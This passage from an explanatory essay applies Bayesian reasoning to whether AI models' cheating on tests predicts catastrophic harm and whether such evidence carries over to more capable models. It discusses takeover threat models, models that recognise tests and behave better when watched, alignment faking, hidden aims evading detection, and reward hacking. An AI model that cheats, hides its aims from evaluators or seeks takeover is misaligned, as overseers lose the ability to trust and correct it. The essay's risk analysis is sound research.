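After four failures, the first reader's probability is about 88% and the second's is about 10%. Including the 50 quiet system-years lowers these only to about 87% and 9%. The first reader's probability is still about nine times the second's, but the gap has grown from 40 to 78 percentage points, even though both readers saw the same evidence and made no mistakes.

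The four failures had a likelihood ratio of 40.5 for the mild link but were much weaker evidence for the severe one. They multiplied the first reader's odds on the severe link by about 9 and the second's by about 2. The second reader already thought a mild link without a severe one was quite likely, and the four failures would be just as probable in that case. So no number of milder failures could raise this reader's probability for the severe link above 10%.

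Only the opposite test results would bring the two readers' estimates close together. If all five models had passed, both readers would have ended below 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in its project with worried experts and doubters. The worried group said it would become less worried if AI had not shown certain dangerous capabilities by 2030.

The reassurance after five passes depends on the simplification, because a model might behave well whenever the stakes are small and still cause a catastrophe. If the first reader assigned a 5% chance to a severe link existing without a mild one, that reader's estimate after five passes would be about 8% instead of 2.7%.

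### Counting related tests as independent

Multiplying the five ratios assumes the tests are independent, but models trained in similar ways may well fail together for reasons unrelated to the link.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters when AI models act as judges. Nine models from seven families each labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is roughly:

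k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, and five were equivalent to about 1.96. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

If the five cheating tests were as correlated as five of Kohli's judges, they would provide about as much evidence as two independent tests. A rough correction for this would lower the ratio from 40.5 to about 4.3, and confidence in the mild link from 98% to 81%. Nobody knows how correlated cheating tests are, but testers could estimate this by checking which models fail the same scenarios.

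Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

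Prompts within a single test can also overlap, because test writers often produce many versions of the same request. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the effective number of prompts is about 29% of the actual number. The 520 prompts would then count as about 153, and the ratio for a clean result would rise from 0.77 to about 0.93. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or a different random starting point.

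### Choosing the likelihoods after the result

The strength of the evidence from the four failures depended on the figures of 60% and 20%. Someone who chooses these figures after seeing the result can reach almost any conclusion. A defender might say that flagged models would fail only 10% of the time without a mild link, which raises the ratio to 576 and confidence in the link to 99.8%. A sceptic might say that the tests were difficult and half of all models would have failed anyway, which lowers the ratio to 1.7 and confidence to 62%. Either failure rate might be right, and we can't determine which from the four failures.

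As in the assessor's example, testers can check the 20% figure. Here they can give the same tests to models that rarely cheat. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers who study AI scheming to include control conditions like this and to state their theories more clearly.

Both sides should also agree on the likelihoods before the tests, as with the 2027 prediction. If they later change which tests count or what counts as a failure, the original likelihood ratios no longer apply. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set a similar condition for their own method. A tester who changes the number of tests or the pass rule after seeing responses must work out the new procedure's error rate separately.

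### Treating survival as strong evidence

At the rates used above, 50 system-years of AI use without a catastrophe barely lower the odds of the severe link. Reducing the odds tenfold would take about 2,300 system-years. A company can't reach that total in a day by running thousands of copies of one model, because the rates apply to whole models in wide use and the copies share the same faults.

Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss survival as evidence altogether. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that we can't infer from the Earth's long survival that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can exist only in places that have escaped such events, however often they occur.

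*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) disagrees. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow it, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is little evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found such people anyway. If the researcher had chosen ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas argues that our own survival is more like the second case. In his view, humanity's continued existence is evidence that the danger was low, although once we know that humanity still exists, learning that nothing has wiped it out adds no information.

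The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids. A catastrophe that killed 50 people or cost $1 billion would leave plenty of people to record it, so its absence is ordinary evidence. That evidence is weak only because both rates being compared are low.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A milder failure can make the severe link more probable, but also make a catastrophe less probable if it frightens people into taking precautions. An assessor who uses one probability for both will get at least one of them wrong.

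Forecasters disagree about which effect is larger. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts about an event in which AI systems deprived many people of basic rights or resources, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Their answers implied that human extinction from AI would be more than twice as likely if this happened by 2030 as if it did not. A commenter found this surprising, since such an event might lead governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the worried group in its other project would lower their estimate after a series of escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because they expected society to respond.

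The same study asked eight superforecasters how informative various events would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The highest-scoring event was large-scale deaths caused by AI, followed by an ineffective response. On average, they expected to learn only 6.34% as much from finding out whether this had happened as from finding out whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. The score is low partly because it accounts for how unlikely they thought the event was, so they could still change their estimates a great deal if it occurred.

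## Decide whether the evidence carries over to more capable models

In the last example, the two readers' estimates for the severe link differed by a factor of nine because one gave the carry-over assumption a probability of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. The assumption is that evidence about milder failures also applies to severe ones, and that evidence about today's models also applies to the stronger models that replace them. The best-known argument against either inference comes from people who expect a catastrophe.

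### Before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. In the second, it would succeed if it tried. Developers can learn from failed tests only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second.

The book's online resources, which MIRI staff helped assemble, compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Someone could first try him out as mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour there would show little about what he would do with an army.

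Researchers might try to build a simulation that puts a weak AI in the state it would be in if it could really take over. They would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the simulation worked. They would also need a theory of how AI minds change with capability before they could apply the results to its successors. The first full test of both theories would be an AI with a real opportunity to take over, and if the theories were wrong, nobody would survive to run a second test. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but say this requires a very good understanding of the system, which they think AI developers lack.

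If this is right, the predictions about earlier systems that Barnett and colleagues ask for can test a theory of catastrophe only to the extent that evidence from those systems carries over to more capable models.

For the cheating claim, the argument gives more reason to doubt a low cheating rate than a high one. A low rate might only mean that the model had little to gain, but a model with a high rate breaks rules even for small rewards, and a larger reward seems unlikely to make it cheat less. Greater ability might reduce cheating, though, if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't do honestly, because stronger models can do more of those tasks.

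The argument also applies fully only to the worst outcomes. An AI agent could cause a disaster on the scale in California's law without being able to defeat humanity, and the survivors could learn from it. Someone who defines severe failure as a disaster of that size can reasonably assign a higher probability to the evidence carrying over than someone worried about extinction.

### What people can learn before the critical try

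In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second.

He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures to experiment on, and that they can study in advance whether AI systems change their behaviour to deceive the people training them. He adds that current training methods don't require a sudden jump from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training a model as it gradually becomes more capable.

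But Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to solve it in time. He also expects some of the biggest questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, whereas engineers usually settle arguments by seeing what breaks. His position is a good argument against a carry-over value near zero, but it doesn't justify 0.9.

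*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that quotes Christiano's distinction, describes progress as a series of smaller problems. Humans first align a system slightly below human level, then humans and that system align the next one, and so on. Each step is easier, but there are more of them. If a safety method had a 95% chance of still working after each step, it would have only about a 60% chance of still working after ten. Small steps are an advantage only if developers check the method after each one and fix whatever has stopped working.

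### Does gradual progress remove the gap?

In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, doubts that there will be a distinct before and after. He notes that AI capabilities have so far grown continuously and that different skills pass human level at different times. He adds that people will also have better AI to defend themselves with. He expects many accidents of growing size well before any AI could kill everyone, and therefore more than one chance to get things right.

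*Continuity Assumptions* argues that if AI progress is gradual, there will be in-between systems, such as AIs that try to deceive people but are bad at it. Researchers could study deception in those systems while it is still easy to catch.

One reply to Barak was that people still have to generalise even if progress is continuous. They have to apply lessons from failures they can observe and learn from to a situation where failure would kill them, however many steps lie in between. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that their argument doesn't depend on thresholds or on how quickly AI improves.

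Danger can also rise faster than capability. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* compares an AI trying to outwit humanity to a chess player whose rating is rising. Under the standard rating formula, a player who climbs from 400 points below an opponent to 400 points above goes from an expected score of about 9% against them to about 91%. How sudden that change is depends on how much each new model improves. Gains of 100 points would put seven models in between, with expected scores from 15% to 85%, while a single gain of 800 points would put none there. But the post also says that dangerous abilities might arrive at different times, which would let researchers study them separately.

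Barak's strongest argument is that a misaligned model that expects a successor with different goals has a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success. A failed attempt would be a very clear warning. For people to see no warning, the model would have to hide its aims perfectly, despite making mistakes at other tasks, and care enough about a takeover by some later model to wait for it.

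A commenter on Barak's post described a situation in which this would not help. Suppose models could reliably hide their aims from capability level 50 upwards, and a takeover became possible at level 100. If the models were willing to cooperate with their successors, researchers could study hidden aims only in models below level 50, but would need methods that work at level 100. The models they caught would also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones bad at hiding. The commenter considered this scenario pessimistic but not implausible, and suggested creating scheming models whose goals conflict, since these would be more likely to take risks or accept deals.

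The incidents of 2026 fit Barak's forecast that visible failures would come before a catastrophe. They are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument allows for any number of earlier failures. Barak also says that people might see a series of growing failures and still not fix the cause. Another participant in the discussion thought this was the most likely outcome, because a company that needs a working model will settle for a patch that makes the problem rarer and harder to detect.

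### Success on the easier problems

Good results so far may be weak evidence about more capable models if the hard alignment problems have not yet appeared. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considered most models of the time fairly well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. He thought developers had mostly faced the easy versions of the problems.

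One of those problems is supervising an AI that is smarter than its supervisors. In 2025, people could still understand what a model had done by reading the record of its work. Another problem is misalignment that a model conceals. The misaligned models that researchers had found were easy to recognise because they wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved in invented scenarios. If we would expect developers to be able to fix such faults in both easy and hard futures, fixing them has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's view of which future is coming.

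Evidence that a claim carries over to larger models is more informative when the claim could have failed at each increase in size. For example, Hubinger and his co-authors argued in early 2023 that a model trained only to predict would remain a predictor, and this stayed true as developers made models much larger. In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself become a catastrophic source of misalignment as models grew. By late 2025, he had lowered this to 1–5%.

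He was more worried about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would. Such training could reward acquiring resources and power, and could produce a model that pretends to be aligned in order to protect its goals. In 2024, he gave this a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. By late 2025, he still considered it the most worrying possibility, because developers had done too little of this training to find out. Whether evidence carries over therefore depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size. A link between cheating and harm that holds across three generations trained the same way might not hold in a fourth trained differently.

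### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves well because it recognises tests creates a special difficulty, since this ability is likely to improve as models become more capable. The error would then grow in the same direction with each generation. If a model never cheats on tests it recognises, the rate that testers observe is:

observed cheating rate = cheating rate when unaware × (1 − share of tests recognised)

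Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks when it doesn't think it is being tested, never cheats when it does, and recognises half its tests. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 10%. Suppose its successor also never cheats on tests it recognises, but it recognises 95% of them and cheats on 30% of tasks otherwise. Testers would then measure 1.5%. The measured rate would fall by 85%, even though the successor cheats 50% more often when it doesn't think it is being tested.

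Models recognise some tests, and Hubinger saw signs in 2025 that they were getting better at it. Researchers cannot easily tell how often this happens, because a model that rarely mentions being tested, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, may still notice. Anyone using the formula to correct a published cheating rate would therefore have to guess what share of the tests the model recognised.

Hubinger recommends testing models on records of real use, such as the work that AI companies' own researchers give them. He expects models to detect even these tests eventually, because past data differ from future data, but he thinks the tests would give researchers more time. He has more hope for looking inside the network. A more capable model may be better at acting well in a test, but it isn't clear that it would be better at doing so without thinking about the test.

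Even a test that no model could recognise would only show how a model behaves in use with its present abilities and opportunities. A more capable model might behave differently, just as Bob might once he had an army, even if he had no idea that his time as mayor was a trial.

### A better model and its predecessor's record

A developer might try to avoid these arguments by claiming only that its new model is at least as safe as the old one. The old model has a long record, so it seems cautious for the developer to use its beliefs about that model as the prior for the new one. Regulators use similar reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave a system at least as safe as before.

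Littlewood and colleagues proved that this prior can be too optimistic once testing begins, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. Suppose, for example, that a company thinks its old agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 tasks or 1 in 10,000. The new agent then completes 1,000 tasks without failing.

If the company uses its belief about the old agent as the prior, this result practically rules out the bad possibility, since an agent that bad would pass only about once in 23,000 attempts. The estimated failure rate then falls to about 1 in 10,000.

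But suppose the upgrade would have improved a bad agent to one failure in 1,000 tasks and left a good agent unchanged. The new agent is then certainly no worse than the old one. An improved bad agent would pass the test 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a good agent, so the company should still give a 29% chance to the higher failure rate. The average is:

0.29 × 0.001 + 0.71 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00036

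That is about 1 failure in 2,800 tasks, 3.6 times the first estimate. The upgrade reduced the bad agent's failures but also made that agent much harder to catch. Before the test, the old belief was cautious, because it implied an average failure rate of 0.5%, compared with 0.055% after the upgrade. After the clean test, the old belief implied the lower rate.

Littlewood and colleagues also worked through a more realistic case where the assessor's belief about the old system is a smooth curve averaging about 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The table gives the expected failures per million demands after clean tests of the new system. The second column uses ordinary Bayesian updating, and the last two columns show the worst cases consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

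| Demands without failure | Old belief used as the prior | Certain the new system is no worse | 90% sure it is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 | 645 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 | 237 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 | 114 |

After 100,000 demands without a failure, the seemingly cautious method gives a figure about a third of the true worst case. A 10% doubt about whether the new system is at least as safe as the old one matters even more, because it keeps the worst case from falling below about 86 per million, however long the tests continue.

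A developer that has trained away visible cheating may be in this company's position. The developer may have good reason to think its new model is no worse than the old one, but its tests may rarely catch the cheating that remains. In AI, it would also be hard to justify certainty that a new model is no worse.

The same mathematics applies when the environment changes but the system doesn't. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of guidance equipment that engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. The new rocket was harder on the equipment than the old one, which the engineers had not expected, and Ariane 5 was lost less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. An AI agent that has written a company's emails for years also enters a new environment when it gets access to the company's bank account, even if the model hasn't changed.

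### Evidence across generations

Researchers can't observe whether a link between a precursor and harm carries over to a catastrophe, but they can observe whether it holds under smaller changes. So far there is little evidence of this kind for the cheating claim. Three successive OpenAI models cheated at fairly similar rates in AISI's hacking tests, but this doesn't show whether the link between cheating and harm was also stable. The table lists observations that researchers could make now.

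| What to observe | Would raise the carry-over value | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The link between cheating and unauthorised actions in one generation of models, and again in the next two | The link is about as strong in all three | It weakens or disappears |
| The same temptation, with different chances of getting away with it | Models that cheat most on ordinary tests also misbehave most when success is likely | Models with good scores misbehave once success is likely |
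| A weak and a strong model that researchers have trained to have the same hidden fault | The test catches both equally often | The test misses the strong model more often |
| Behaviour in ordinary tests and in repeats of real work | The difference stays small | The difference grows with each generation |
| Forecasts of a new model's behaviour, recorded before its release | The errors stay small as models improve | The errors grow |
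| The history of each serious incident | Smaller failures of the same kind came first | The models involved had clean records |

The second row describes the closest available test of the argument about Bob. Researchers could give agents in a simulated company a chance to move money without permission, and vary how closely someone seems to be checking the accounts. Suppose a model with a low cheating rate takes the money in 1% of runs when discovery is likely and in 40% when it is unlikely. Its low cheating rate would be poor evidence about what it would do with a better opportunity. If the model took the money in 1% of runs in both conditions, the carry-over value should rise, provided the model believed the set-up was real.

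Results like these could change the second reader's 0.1, but only within limits. Suppose that reader got 0.1 by multiplying a 50% chance that the link survives into the next generation of models by a 20% chance that it then also holds for severe failures. The 50% reflects complete uncertainty about how often such links last. If the link held in the next two generations, the track-record formula (n + 1) / (n + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession, would raise the 50% to 75% for the following generation and the carry-over value to 0.15. If the link failed both times, the 50% would fall to 25% and the carry-over value to 0.05.

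The track record is weaker evidence about models several generations ahead. After two successes, the same reasoning gives only a 37.5% chance that the link holds in all of the next five generations. The estimate also depends on those generations resembling the earlier ones, and a new training method could make them different.

Even if the reader were certain that the link would survive every new generation, the carry-over value would rise only to 0.2. A higher value would require a reason to raise the 20%, such as evidence that the same tendency causes both small and large violations, or that models behave no worse as their opportunities grow. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that all such evidence comes from models that could not have won.

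## Identify the questions on which sceptics and defenders divide

If one person gives the carry-over assumption a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, arguing about cheating rates won't settle their disagreement. They would do better to look for their cruxes, which are questions whose answers, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. LessWrong's *Double Crux* gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in because one believes there are crocodiles in it and the other believes there aren't. If either changed their mind about the crocodiles, they would also change their mind about swimming, so whether there are crocodiles is a crux for both.

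We can test whether a question is a crux by changing its answer, keeping the other answers fixed and seeing how much the conclusion changes. Suppose a defender and a sceptic both learn that four of five flagged models failed in realistic work, as in the earlier two-stage example. The numbers below are again illustrative.

| | Defender | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the mild link before the test | 50% | 5% |
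| Likelihood ratio of the test result | 40.5 | 1 |
| Chance that the link carries over to severe failures | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Confidence in the severe link afterwards | 88% | 0.5% |

The sceptic uses a ratio of 1 because they think a model's behaviour in a test is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This sceptic takes the doubting side on every question, which few real people do.

### Do mild and severe failures share causes?

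Defenders such as Gray Swan say that they do, because both can come from one habit learned in training. Sceptics think cheating may be closer to an ordinary bug. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes Dean (an alias), a doubter who took this view in the Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried experts and doubters. Dean said that so-called power-seeking tends to make a system worse at its task. His example was a program that plays Mario by standing still, because that is the easiest way to satisfy a badly defined score.

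If the defender agreed with Dean and lowered the carry-over chance from 0.9 to 0.1, their confidence in the severe link would fall from 88% to 10%. No other single change would affect the defender's confidence as much.

Some evidence could arrive before a catastrophe, for example from the two-grader trial, but that trial could not show whether catastrophes have the same cause as smaller violations.

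### Do models behave alike in tests and when the stakes are real?

Yudkowsky and Soares say we can't assume so, because a model that could win has options that a weaker model never had. Stella, a worried participant in the project, gave a different reason, arguing that a model trained on human data might copy human behaviour without the mental processes behind it, and then act in unintended ways in a new situation. It could do this without recognising a test or hiding anything.

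Christiano thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. Dean also sided with the defenders on this question. He expected people to catch any deceptive system below superhuman level, partly because deception uses up resources and complicates a system's behaviour.

If the defender decided that the test result was uninformative, their confidence in the severe link would fall from 88% to 45%. For present models, developers could soon get evidence on whether such results are informative by repeating real work as a test, but they could not do this for a model with opportunities that no earlier model has had.

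### Can theory alone justify a prior?

The project's worried participants trusted theory more than the doubters did. One doubter, Gus, objected to risk assessments based on thought experiments instead of evidence.

The project's two groups divided very clearly over how much a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. If, by 2030, there were a solution that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work, the worried group's median estimate of that risk would fall from 25% to 2%, while the doubters' would stay at 0.1%. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, so they differed only about its effect on the risk. The disagreement may be partly about whom they trust, since the worried group would have chosen the experts who judged the solution.

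In the illustrative example, lowering the defender's starting confidence in the mild link from 50% to 5% reduces their final confidence in the severe link from 88% to 61%. The drop is moderate because the test result makes up for much of the lower starting confidence. Without the test, the same change would have reduced confidence in the severe link from 45% to 4.5%.

The low carry-over chance of 0.1 is also based largely on theory, so a sceptic who rejects theory should say that they don't know whether the link carries over, not that it probably doesn't. Lohn describes a way to express this uncertainty in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If a die has a star on one side and possibly on three others, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Someone who trusts the tests but no theory of carry-over could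 likewise give a range for the severe link, perhaps from 10% to 88%.

Evidence on this question can only be indirect. If a theory of AI misbehaviour keeps making specific predictions that turn out to be right, people have more reason to trust what it implies about cases they can't observe.

### Which analogues count?

Defenders can cite the reactor record, and sceptics can cite the heart drugs. The project's participants had a similar dispute about history. Blake, a doubter, compared the worried group's scenarios to fears about the Y2K bug, while worried participants pointed to species that died out after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

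Wesley, a worried participant, argued that nobody should start out extremely confident, because different comparisons lead to different priors. This is a good objection to the doubters' very low numbers, and it applies equally to a carry-over chance of 0.9.

Suppose each side's choice of analogues has doubled the odds in its own favour. If the defender adopted the sceptic's analogues, the odds of carry-over would fall by a factor of four, from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and confidence in the severe link would fall from 88% to 68%. Most of the evidence on this question already exists.

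### How severe must an outcome be?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the test that matters is the first AI that could take over, while Barak thinks people can learn from smaller accidents before that. If recoverable harm is enough to validate the claim, a defender can cite 98% confidence in the mild link instead of 88% in the severe one, which is a small change. For someone who trusts the tests but gives carry-over only a 10% chance, the same change raises confidence from 10% to 98%, so their conclusion depends almost entirely on how severe the harm must be to validate the claim.

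The project's forecasts also depended on how bad the outcome was. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final median was about 170 times the doubters'. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median was 32% and the doubters' was 1%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

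No observation can settle how severe an outcome has to be to count, because people have to choose the threshold. They should choose it before they see the results.

### Disputes that only look like cruxes

Whether the cheating claim is "falsifiable" is not a crux for most people. If the defender and the sceptic agreed to call it "weakly testable in advance", their estimates would still be 88% and 0.5%. In another essay titled *Double Crux*, Alice wants more spending on space exploration and Bob thinks it would be a waste. The essay recommends that they ask what they would need to know about the universe to settle the matter, instead of repeating their positions. For the cheating claim, that means asking about causes and behaviour before arguing about the right word.

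Some factual questions are not cruxes either. The answers to six of the project's 37 questions would not have changed the estimate of the median person in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing before AI systems were deployed.

Another of the six questions was whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing subgoals useful for almost any aim, such as acquiring resources. Both groups considered this tendency important, but one participant objected that the answer depended entirely on who decided what counted as an example. A question about a real crux can therefore fail to reveal it if the question is badly worded.

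### When the disagreement is about costs

Two people can agree on every probability and still require different proof before they act. Suppose a company and a regulator both think a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. Delaying the model would cost the company $60 million, and it would cost the public the same amount in lost benefits. A catastrophe would cost the public $1 billion, but it would cost the company only $300 million, because the company would go bankrupt before paying for the rest. The expected losses from release are:

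company: 0.10 × $300 million = $30 million

public: 0.10 × $1 billion = $100 million

The company should release the model if it considers only its own losses, since $30 million is less than the cost of delay. The regulator should delay it. The company would need a probability above 20% to change its mind, and the regulator would need one below 6%.

If the company and the regulator both used the assessor's likelihoods from the start, frequent cheating would raise the probability to 25% and persuade the company to wait. Infrequent cheating would lower it to about 5% and persuade the regulator to allow the release. They would agree about what the evidence means, but the company would need evidence of danger before it waited, and the regulator would need evidence of safety before it allowed the release.

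Conversely, people with very different estimates may want the same precautions. Gus, whose group's median estimate was far below the worried group's, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant thought the policy response to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance.

### Sceptical of one claim and a defender of the other

The questions that divide sceptics and defenders also depend on whether a claim is alarming or reassuring. Whether a catastrophe could happen by a route unrelated to cheating matters much more for a reassuring claim. If the assessor found such a route, with a 5% chance of causing one, the total risk for a model that rarely cheats would roughly double, from about 5% to 10%, while the risk for a model that cheats often would rise only from 25% to 29%.

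Different testing errors can also undermine the two claims. A low cheating rate is falsely reassuring if models behave better in tests than in use. Testers can provoke cheating with impossible tasks that rarely occur in ordinary work, in which case a high rate may overstate the danger.

It can therefore be consistent to accept one claim and doubt the other. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, and that 10% of harmful models and 1% of harmless ones cheat on more than half their tests. A model that cheats this often then has a 53% chance of being harmful, while a model that doesn't still has a 9% chance. Someone who believes these figures should defend the claim that frequent cheating is a sign of danger, but expect little reassurance from its absence.

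Google DeepMind's safety case has the opposite pattern, because it rests on the claim that a model needs certain abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. Suppose that 99% of harmful models and 90% of harmless ones have those abilities, and that a model has a 10% risk of being harmful. Finding the abilities would raise that risk only to 11%, but finding them absent would lower it to about 1%.

If frequent cheating is evidence that a model is dangerous, infrequent cheating must be at least some evidence against it. Anyone who accepts one of these claims and rejects the other should be able to estimate what share of harmful models and what share of harmless models would fail the test.

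### When opponents named their own cruxes

The project's participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the doubters' would not change. The doubters would learn most if superforecasters became more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such changes mainly as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, but each group trusted its own experts to recognise that evidence much more than the other group's experts.

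The best question for bringing opponents together was whether METR or a similar group would find certain dangerous abilities by 2030. Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a worried participant, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so they would disagree more. The two would move closer only if evaluators did not find them, because Yael's estimate would then fall to 19.4%.

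Some worried participants would even find a positive result reassuring. Zoe said she would be a bit less worried if evaluators were good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030, though she was partly answering a different question, about how well people would respond to a danger.

People can also be wrong about their own cruxes. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates. But six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six cited the response of policymakers or the public to AI risk. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

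Their answers also changed when they had more time to think. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion in damage. In ten-minute forecasts, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe after such events was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%. A defender or sceptic who names a crux should therefore write down how much they expect its answer to change their estimate, and check later whether the estimate changed by that much.

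### Ranking the cruxes

The table at the end ranks the five cruxes by how much each one alone would change the defender's confidence. The order would differ for other people, and for this sceptic the question about tests has the largest effect. One change can undermine the defender's conclusion because it depends on several things all being true. But no single answer would raise the sceptic's confidence above 7%, because the sceptic has several separate reasons for doubt. If the sceptic changed their mind about both shared causes and tests, it would rise to 61%.

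This may help explain why the project found no question that removed much of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how participants would respond to several surprising events together, so they could not tell whether a combination would have reduced the disagreement more. People with very low estimates are also limited in how much they can expect to change them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise that estimate above 1%.

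| Crux | Defender's 88% becomes | Sceptic's 0.5% becomes | Could evidence arrive before a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do mild and severe failures share causes? | 10% | 4.5% | Partly, from training trials and the causes of real incidents |
| Do models behave alike in tests and when the stakes are real? | 45% | 6.8% | Yes for present models, but not for much more capable ones |
| Can theory alone justify a prior? | 61% | 5% | Only indirectly, from how well theories predict milder events |
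| Which analogues count? | 68% | 1.5% | Yes, most of it already exists |
| How severe must an outcome be? | 98% | 5% | No, people have to agree on a threshold |
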